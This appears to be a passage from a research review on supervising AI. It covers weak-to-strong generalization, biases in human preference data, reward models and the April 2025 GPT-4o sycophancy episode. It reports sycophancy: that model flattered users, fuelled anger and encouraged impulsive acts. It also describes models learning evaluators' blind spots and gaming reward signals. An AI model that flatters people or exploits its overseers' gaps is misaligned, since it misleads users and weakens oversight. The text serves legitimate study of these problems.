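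To counter this, the researchers changed the training target to a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer. Suppose the label is "no" but the student leans towards "yes". If the two have equal weight, training pulls the student towards a 50 per cent probability of "yes" instead of zero. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI reported that it did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

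### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student must improve on its supervisor under certain conditions, and by how much. Their result uses the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the supervisor's labels and the trained student's predictions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

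If the supervisor's mean squared error is 2 and the misfit between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels is 0.5, the student's error is at most 1.5. A larger misfit therefore means a larger improvement over the supervisor.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of predictions is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The predictions available to the student form a region, and training takes the student to the point in that region closest to the supervisor, called the projection. If the truth also lies in the region, and the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor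 to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

"No dents" means the region is convex, so the average of any two rules the student could learn is another rule it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer. The theorem also assumes unlimited labels, though a second version allows for limited labels and a student that can only approximate the truth. In experiments on artificial data and on predicting molecular properties such as solubility, the gain was close to the misfit. The theorems don't cover classification.

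The most important condition here is that the truth lies in the student's region. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) illustrates what can happen otherwise with two possible worlds that have the same supervisor, student and misfit (1). The student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in the first world and 1 higher in the second. The supervisor uses a feature that the student lacks, wrongly in the first world and rightly in the second, and the student discards that part of the labels in both. Telling the two worlds apart requires some true labels.

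### A copied error and a corrected one

Suppose the correct amount for a car to slow down is R + A, where R stands for rain and A for ambulances. Each is present in half the scenes, independently of the other, and counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent. The supervisor overlooks ambulances but reacts to red trees (T), which are also present in half the scenes, so its labels are R + T. Its mean squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from the ambulances and 1 from the trees.

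The table shows what four students would learn from unlimited labels if each found the linear rule that best fit those labels. The last column gives the gap recovered, calculated from errors instead of accuracies.

| Features the student has | What it learns | Misfit | Student's error | Ceiling's error | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, A and T | R + T | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| R and A | R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
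| R only | R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| One "hazard" feature, R + A | ½(R + A) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 75% |

The first student can express everything in the labels, so it copies both errors. Burns and colleagues found a similar result when they gave a supervisor a subset of the student's features for answering science questions, and the student did hardly any better than the supervisor. When they instead used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

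The second student corrects the error about trees because it has no feature for tree colour. It can recognise ambulances, but it copies the error about them because the labels are no higher when an ambulance is present. The best-fitting rule therefore gives ambulances no weight, and the student drives exactly like the third one, which can't detect them.

The fourth student does best. Its earlier training combined rain and ambulances into one feature, so it also applies what it learns about rain from the labels to ambulances. As a result, it responds too weakly to rain, but its total error is a quarter of the supervisor's.

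Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this pattern into a theorem. They consider each model's principal representation, the part of its internal activity that behaves the same way on new cases as on the training sample. The average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's is then approximately

‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n.

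Here y is the list of true answers for n training cases. The factor I − P_w removes whatever the supervisor's principal representation can express, and P_s keeps only what the student's can express. The student therefore copies the supervisor's mistakes that come from a missing feature and that the student's own features can reproduce.

In one example, the supervisor's main feature is a noisy version of the right answer, and its mean squared error is 0.4. Of this, 0.16 comes from predictions that are systematically too close to zero and 0.24 from the noise. The student's main feature is the right answer itself, so it can copy the supervisor's bias toward zero but not the noise, which leaves it with an error of 0.16.

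A student model can correct its supervisor's errors even if it reproduces its training labels almost exactly. It memorises the noise in those labels using thousands of minor features, which have almost no effect on its answers to new cases.

The researchers also used the two representations to estimate, without any true labels, how much a student would copy its supervisor's errors. In tests with 52 language models, the estimates closely tracked the students' actual errors.

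A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its student's accuracy. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether the supervisors' largest error falls outside the features the student can represent.

### Random errors and missing features

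Suppose developers trained a hundred copies of a supervisor, each on a different sample of noisy but unbiased labels. Some copies would react too strongly to rain and others too weakly, and averaging their outputs would largely cancel these errors. Statisticians call this part of the error "variance." If none of the copies could detect ambulances, averaging wouldn't help, and the error that remained would be "bias."

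*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied variance. In its example, one model might recognise a car's make from the logo and another from the shape of the bodywork. If the supervisor relies on the bodywork, the random errors in its training affect how it interprets bodywork. For a student that relies on the logo, these errors act like random noise in the labels, which it can average out.

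Let d_w be the number of independent features the supervisor uses, d_s the number the student uses, and k the overlap between them. With N labels from the supervisor, and assuming that the features follow a normal distribution,

student's variance / supervisor's variance = [k + (d_s / N)(d_w − k)] / d_w.

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first doesn't. The researchers ran simulations with 200 supervisor features and 100 student features. For models of that size, the formula gives these ratios:

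| Labels from the supervisor | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 45.0% |

When a student and its supervisor share many of the same errors, adding more labels soon stops helping. This fits experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which students gained less from supervisors that resembled them.

The result gives much less reason for hope about bias. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is no greater than the supervisor's plus any error from the limits of the student's own features. They also assume that both models have features good enough to do the task almost perfectly, which largely rules out a supervisor that can't detect ambulances. When they reduced the random noise in the simulations until it mattered about as much as the limits of the features, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

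Systematic errors can survive even when both models have every feature they need. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors that learn from unbalanced data, such as photographs in which most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A model trained on these may partly learn to recognise the background. The researchers proved that, with enough labels, the student beats its supervisor if unusual backgrounds are equally common in both models' training data. If they are not equally common, the student may not beat its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

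A student can also improve on its supervisor without having any feature that the supervisor lacks. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a student and a supervisor that choose from the same set of rules. The student sees too few labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly, and the paper proposes this limit as a source of improvement. The benefits may also grow with scale, since *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error falls faster than the supervisor's. But a student that beats its supervisor may only have removed some noise, without filling in a missing feature.

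### Learning a feature during training

The most hopeful reading of these results is that a capable student will supply, from its earlier training, whatever its supervisor is missing. Earlier training may not even be necessary, since Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a student that starts with random weights and learns a feature its supervisor can't use.

The artificial images contain easy signals, hard signals or both. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is too simple to use the hard signals, so it can only guess when an image contains no easy ones. When an image contains both, the easy signal usually leads the supervisor to the right label, and the student can learn from that label that the hard signal matters too. The student can then classify images that contain only the hard signal.

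A supervisor might recognise ambulances only when their lights are flashing. A student trained on its labels could still learn what an ambulance looks like, and then slow down for one with its lights off.

The proof requires enough images with both signals, and these must be considerably more common than images with only the hard signal. When there are relatively few images overall, there must still be enough to keep the student's memorised noise from doing harm. With plenty of images, the student learns the hard signal early, while its predictions still differ from some of the supervisor's labels. In the researchers' simulations, training the student until it matched every label raised its error back to nearly the supervisor's level.

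Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student reward model. Its earlier training has narrowed the search for the right feature from d dimensions to a much smaller number, s, but hasn't identified the feature. They prove that the student can then find it with a number of labelled examples that grows roughly as s^1.5 and doesn't depend on d. The student also keeps most of what it had learned about other tasks. Awano and Suzuki connect their work to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to use or report what it has learned but doesn't show.

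However, the supervisor in this proof has already learned the feature. Every unit in its network must respond to almost exactly the right combination of inputs, and the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student is guaranteed to locate the feature. The theorem explains how a student with useful prior knowledge can learn efficiently from a specialist, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor that never detects ambulances.

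### When the student lacks the feature too

The third student in the table recovers 100 per cent of the gap even though it never slows down for an ambulance, because its ceiling is a copy of itself trained on the correct values, and that copy can't detect ambulances either. The formula from Xue and colleagues has the same limitation, because P_s removes anything the student can't express. For the ambulance error, the formula gives 1 for the second student and 0 for the third, though both make the same mistakes. So a student can look like a complete success on these measures while sharing a blind spot with its supervisor.

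Blending the student's own answers into the training target doesn't help when the student makes the same error as the supervisor. If the supervisor's label and the student's answer are both "keep driving", the blend is also "keep driving", and training makes the student more certain of that answer.

The mechanism Oh and colleagues describe could still work if the student's camera shows ambulances clearly enough and the supervisor reacts to something that tends to accompany them, because the supervisor's labels would then carry information about ambulances.

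A student that has the feature but ignores it has a better chance of correcting the error, but only if its earlier training linked ambulances to something the labels reward, as the hazard feature does in the table. Such a link is plausible for a language model trained on driving manuals, which cover both slowing down in heavy rain and giving way to ambulances. Learning from labels about rain might then make the model drive more carefully around ambulances too. A link is less plausible for a feature that most people overlook, because they will seldom have written about it.

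### From small models to people

The supervisors in these experiments were other models, and Burns and colleagues point out that human supervisors might be different. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The large students in the 2023 experiments had no such practice at imitating small models, and the larger they were, the less they agreed with their supervisors' mistakes.

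Whether a student corrects its supervisor's errors depends heavily on how easily it can imitate them. Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same number of errors in different patterns. When the errors were all in the longest questions, students learned them much faster than a real supervisor's errors. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. Human errors can also be simple and regular. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear. This simple rule can explain a lot of human feedback, so training strongly favors learning it.

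That paper proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's faults, during training, and a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This could separate some of the evaluator's errors from the behaviour developers want, but developers can describe only the faults they know about.

The second difference is that the students' earlier training data probably included versions of the benchmark tasks, for example in online discussions. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this by using image models that had been trained on pictures without labels, with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the supervisor. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time and the better of its students 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent for that student. Students can therefore use knowledge that nobody taught them explicitly, although here the relevant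 features were visible in the pictures.

In all these experiments the researchers had the true answers, so they could check whether the student had improved. EleutherAI found that results varied a lot between datasets, and argues that developers supervising a superhuman model would also need a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

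## What human preference data records

How far a model copies its evaluators' mistakes depends on the pattern those mistakes follow. Researchers can look for such patterns in preference datasets, many of which are public. Each dataset records people's choices in thousands of comparisons.

Researchers who study human preference datasets often choose a feature in advance, such as length or politeness, and test whether people prefer answers that have it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds the features automatically, so it can also find features that researchers didn't think to test.

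### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset's *measurable preferences* are the features that differ between the two answers in a pair, such as when only one answer uses bullet points. Its *expressed preferences* are the features that predict which answer the evaluator chose. If evaluators tend to choose the answers with bullet points, a preference for bullet points is one of the dataset's expressed preferences.

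Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and on how developers produced the answers, so researchers can study them before anyone votes. Expressed preferences also depend on the evaluators. A dataset can therefore record no preference about a feature either because the answers never differed on it or because the difference didn't affect people's choices.

The method has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then subtract one answer's list from the other's.
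2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each list from a handful of features. Here it had 32 features to work with and used about four for any one pair. A positive value means that the first answer has more of the feature, and a negative value means that the second does.
3. Describe each feature in plain language. A language model looks at five pairs with large values and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". A second model reads 300 other pairs and decides which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's values.
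4. Fit a regression for each feature:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The regression estimates α, β and γ from people's choices. Without the length term, the estimated effect of a feature that mostly occurs in long answers would include the effect of length.

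The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. They compare how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival with how often it wins when it has less, holding the difference in length constant. Because the order of the two answers is random, an effect of +19 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 60 per cent of the time.

### What people chose

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. LMArena contains votes by visitors to a public website who compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. For PRISM and Community Alignment, people talked with chatbots about values. In the Reddit dataset, upvotes on human comments count as choices. The table gives some of the results for these five.

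| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
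| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

A few features of this kind account for much of what is predictable about people's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the features scored 0.672 on average and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The features captured 67 per cent of the reward model's improvement over guessing, averaged across the datasets, and 84 per cent of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. Their share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93 per cent in LMArena to 30 per cent in HH-RLHF.

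Some evaluators for Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4 per cent of these explanations mentioned at least one of the features the method found in the pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for features chosen at random from those it did not find. The method did not use the explanations, so this is decent evidence that the features are related to people's reasons.

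The datasets often record conflicting preferences. HH-RLHF evaluators preferred chatbots that refused unethical requests, whereas refusing was the behavior most likely to lose votes in LMArena. Reddit and LMArena users favored responses with flippant jokes, but HH-RLHF evaluators disfavored them. Developers commonly mix several datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

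People can also disagree within a dataset. Evaluators in Community Alignment chose lists over prose by a wide margin, but the researchers estimate that 18 per cent of them preferred prose. A reward model fitted to everybody's choices would learn to favour lists even for the people who prefer prose.

The result for sustainability is easy to misread. Evaluators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. In one example, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer lectured them about renting clothes and buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment evaluators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. However, the comparisons record only which answer won, so a reward model trained on them could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people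 who asked about it.

The preference against uncertainty in HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. People may have wanted chatbots to stop dodging questions they could answer. A model trained on those choices could learn to sound certain about everything, and an evaluator who doesn't know the answer either cannot tell whether that certainty is justified.

### Reversing a thousand votes

In LMArena, the feature for refusals was strongest in pairs where one chatbot refused a toxic request and the other complied. People overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It picked the right answer to 8.9 per cent of the safety questions, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

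The researchers then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss in other areas such as mathematics and following instructions. The same change shifted the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

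These voters noticed refusals and disliked them, so they had no blind spot there, but the researchers judged the answers by a different standard. The repair was possible because the answers differed on the feature, the votes depended on it, and somebody outside the dataset could say that the preference was wrong. If the voters had missed the feature, the method would have found no preference to reverse.

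### What the method leaves out

The effects are correlations. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features cause people's choices, and their regression controls only for length. For example, answers with plenty of Markdown may come from better chatbots, in which case people could be voting for the content. A reward model can learn the association whether or not the feature causes the choice.

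The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming questions. Their results therefore don't show how much people reward accuracy compared with formatting, which is the most important comparison when evaluators may be missing errors.

The method is also likely to miss rare features, because the autoencoder has only 32 features to describe every difference between the answers and has to concentrate on common ones. It would probably also overlook a small change with large consequences, such as a wrong digit in the dose of a medicine, because the two answers would have almost the same embedding. A list of expressed preferences is therefore a good guide to what evaluators usually respond to, but not to the unusual cases where a blind spot does most harm.

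### Answers that never differ

Even a perceptive evaluator can't express a preference about a feature on which the answers never differ. Suppose that an answer's reward includes a term w × f, where f is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this term contributes

w × (f(A) − f(B))

to the difference between the two rewards. If both answers have the feature, or neither does, the contribution is zero for every value of w. If that is true of every pair, no number of comparisons can reveal w.

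Suppose an evaluator can always tell ambulances from vans, but the car can't. The evaluator compares two recordings of the car driving past an ambulance without slowing down. They may choose the one with the smoother ride, which tells the developers about smoothness but not about the failure to pull over. If the car happens to pull over once in a thousand runs, only about 20 of every 10,000 pairs will show it pulling over in one recording and driving on in the other. Scoring each recording separately would at least let the evaluator give both a low score.

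Chatbots' answers show little variation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only produces secular answers, comparisons between its answers can't show that the first group exists.

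To find out how common this is, the researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts, and had 21 language models respond to the same prompts. They looked at two contrasts from research on values around the world, one between traditional and secular values, and the other between survival values, which stress economic and physical security, and self-expression. People's preferences varied widely on both. The models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

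Drawing more answers from the same model added little variety in the values they reflected. Evaluators usually see at most four answers. Of the sets of four, 15 per cent included at least one answer that reflected traditional values, and 30 per cent included at least one that reflected survival values. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their choice of words more random, didn't reliably increase the variety of values either.

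Zhang and colleagues then tested what a model could learn from such answers. For prompts from PRISM, they used three sources of candidate answers: repeated samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and sets of four answers that the Llama model generated at once when asked for answers that "represent diverse values". They call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. GPT-4o, as the evaluator, always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models.

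With the first two sets of candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. With the third, they won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was the evaluator throughout, and it had matched human labels in 78 to 86 per cent of test pairs, depending on the contrast. Although GPT-4o could usually tell the difference, training on its choices led to almost no improvement until the candidates differed in the relevant way. Responses from the 21 models lacked this variety because the models shared the same habits.

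The remedy worked because the Llama model could already write traditional answers but didn't do so by default. Other models could too. Averaged across models, asking for variety raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent. A car that can't distinguish ambulances from vans could also vary its driving if asked, but that wouldn't make it more likely to pull over for ambulances than for vans.

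Movva and colleagues found differences between two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, that they think are probably due to how the answers were sampled. Participants in both were told to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers were sampled independently from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model asked for variety and differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

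### Answers that differ in the wrong ways

Candidate answers can also differ in features that nobody wants the model to learn. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied a shortcut in which developers label a large model's answer as preferred over a smaller model's, instead of asking anyone to choose. The large model's answers are usually better, but they also have their own distinctive style.

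Suppose the large model uses a certain feature in a share p₁ of its answers and the small one in a share p₂. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when both answers had it or both lacked it, would identify the "preferred" answer with accuracy

½ + ½|p₁ − p₂|.

If the large model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the small one in 30 per cent, bullet points alone give the right label 75 per cent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't change this. The gap in bullet point use can also vary with the kind of prompt. With a larger pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so bullet points tend to predict the label less well, although they still help if better models generally use more of them.

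The researchers trained a small language model on answers from many models, ranked by another language model, and its scores rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points across four benchmarks. When they used answers from single pairs of models instead, its scores fell by an average of 0.14 points. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the difference. The experiment had no human evaluators, so it isolates the effect of the candidate answers. It shows that a model can learn to favour a style that no evaluator preferred.

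### Why easily judged features carry weight

Even when the answers differ on an important feature, evaluators may give it little weight. They often rely instead on *salient cues*, features that people notice easily and weigh heavily whether or not they reflect quality.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad.

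In a second experiment, students proposed salaries for programmers who would work in a particular computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in it and had an average grade of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and averaged 4.9. The salary figures appear in a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

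| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer from students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Average offer from students who saw only that candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The students had a clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant, with scores of 3.7 and 2.1 on a four-point scale. They largely disregarded the experience that the job called for when they had nothing to compare it with.

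The 1999 review describes what a person needs to know to use a figure like this. Suppose two business school applicants score 610 and 590 on an entrance test. An assessor who sees only one of them, and knows only that higher is better, will give either applicant about the same rating. If the assessor learns that the average is 600, 610 looks good and 590 looks bad. Knowing the highest and lowest possible scores lets the assessor make finer distinctions.

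The first of these assessors can read the score and cares about it, but the rating doesn't vary with the score and so carries no information about it. An evaluator can therefore see a relevant fact and still contribute as little as someone who never saw it. Hsee and colleagues add that the ignorance is rarely so complete, since most people can guess that a score of zero is bad.

Much of what matters in a chatbot's answer is hard to judge. A reader can see at a glance that an answer has headings and references, but checking whether the references support the claims may take an hour, and a reader without specialist knowledge may still be unable to tell.

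In these experiments, seeing two options side by side made the difficult attribute easier to use, so this problem should affect preference comparisons less than scores given to one answer at a time. But the participants knew that more entries and more experience were better, whereas someone who compares two technical arguments may see that they differ without knowing which is sound.

Comparing answers can also draw attention to the wrong differences. The French government runs a website where people compare chatbots. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) note that differences in language and style stand out more when people see answers in pairs than when they use one chatbot alone.

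It is also not always clear whether people judge better when they see options together or one at a time. Hsee and colleagues review a study in which people judged settlements of a dispute between neighbours. Of those who saw two settlements together, 75 per cent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent found the equal split more acceptable. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, says such findings leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

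### What an answer leaves out

The students in Hsee's experiments could see the number of entries, but when an answer leaves something out, nothing on the page reminds the reader of it. The experiments didn't test omissions directly, but they suggest when a comparison would help.

An answer that recommends a painkiller without warning that it is dangerous for people who take blood thinners may seem complete when read alone. A reader who compares it with an answer that gives the warning can easily see the omission and take it into account, even if they knew nothing about the danger before. If both answers leave out the warning, comparing them is no better than reading either one alone. This is likely when both come from a model that ignores the danger, so comparisons are least useful for exposing omissions that the model makes consistently.

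### Errors in fluent answers

Evaluators also miss errors that are visible in the answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved more of the wrong answers after RLHF had made those answers more persuasive. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed answers from several chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators often mixed up criteria that the researchers had tried to keep separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

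If an evaluator's rating for correctness partly reflects fluency, asking for separate ratings won't fully separate the two. However, the exact cause of the shift is unclear because the researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms from round to round. Harder material, a different form and tiredness could all have contributed.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found very little preference for long, cheerful or polite answers in the HH-RLHF dataset. Chosen responses were longer than rejected ones by an average of only 16 characters, or about three words. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness, where 0 means no linear relationship. Refusals were about equally common among chosen and rejected responses.

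This is a useful check on the simplest account of human feedback, but it isn't conclusive. Movva and colleagues' features explained the least in HH-RLHF, so weak effects there don't necessarily mean weak effects in LMArena. Opposing preferences can also cancel out in an average. HH-RLHF evaluators disliked answers that deflected questions, but also answers that went along with violent requests. Refusing therefore helps with some prompts and hurts with others, so the overall rates can be equal even if people care a great deal about refusals.

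Oprea and Bâra themselves found signs of such interactions. When they gave their best reward model four extra measurements (length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity to the prompt), its score for predicting people's choices rose from 0.74 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that features with weak individual effects can matter in combination. This evidence suggests that human preferences involve more than length and politeness, and that the cues that matter depend on the prompt and on who is judging. A reward model may also exaggerate the cues it learns.

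### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the limits of these signals when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

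OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Most checks before release came out well. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

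Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. It also had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked the signals to show it in enough detail. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

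In Movva and colleagues' terms, agreeableness was a measurable preference, because the old and new versions differed on it, and users seem to have expressed a preference for it. A thumbs-up couldn't record how constant agreement affected someone who came back day after day. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

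The testers' unease was the kind of minority signal that averages hide. They noticed a change but did not identify it as sycophancy, and their remarks included no figure to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI's account gives no figures for those results either, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had monitored the model for two days and concluded that it was behaving badly. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the effects, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and block future releases based on qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests looked good.

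## How the reward model adds gaps of its own

At least part of the problem in the GPT-4o episode was what users rewarded. Even good feedback can fail, because the policy usually learns from a reward model's scores rather than from the feedback itself.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the result on comparisons. The policy also starts from a pretrained model, often a closely related one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) advise choosing a reward model of the same lineage as the policy, because the trained policy can otherwise turn out much worse. The range of base models is also narrow. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard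 in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models.

Suppose an evaluator always notices ambulances, and so objects to driving on in 50 of the 1,000 look-alike scenes. The developers, however, build the reward model from the same network as the car's policy. If that network can't distinguish ambulances from vans, the reward model can learn only that people approve of driving on in 95 per cent of these scenes, and it will give driving on the same high score in all 1,000. The evaluator's labels still contain information about the ambulances, but the car doesn't receive it because it learns only from the scores.

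If the network registers ambulances but ignores them, enough labels should close the gap. How many that takes is a matter for experiment.

### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the base model's influence on ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they had each reward model score a long list of one-word answers, then ranked the words by score.

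The words came from a dictionary psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed in rankings for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based models and 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based ones. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning, which suggests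 that it comes from pretraining.

These reward models also differed in their training data, so the researchers trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences from a collection called Skywork, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. With a second collection, they varied the number of preferences from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the gap, and offsetting the difference between the two base models seemed to take about 100,000 preferences or more. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 preferences.

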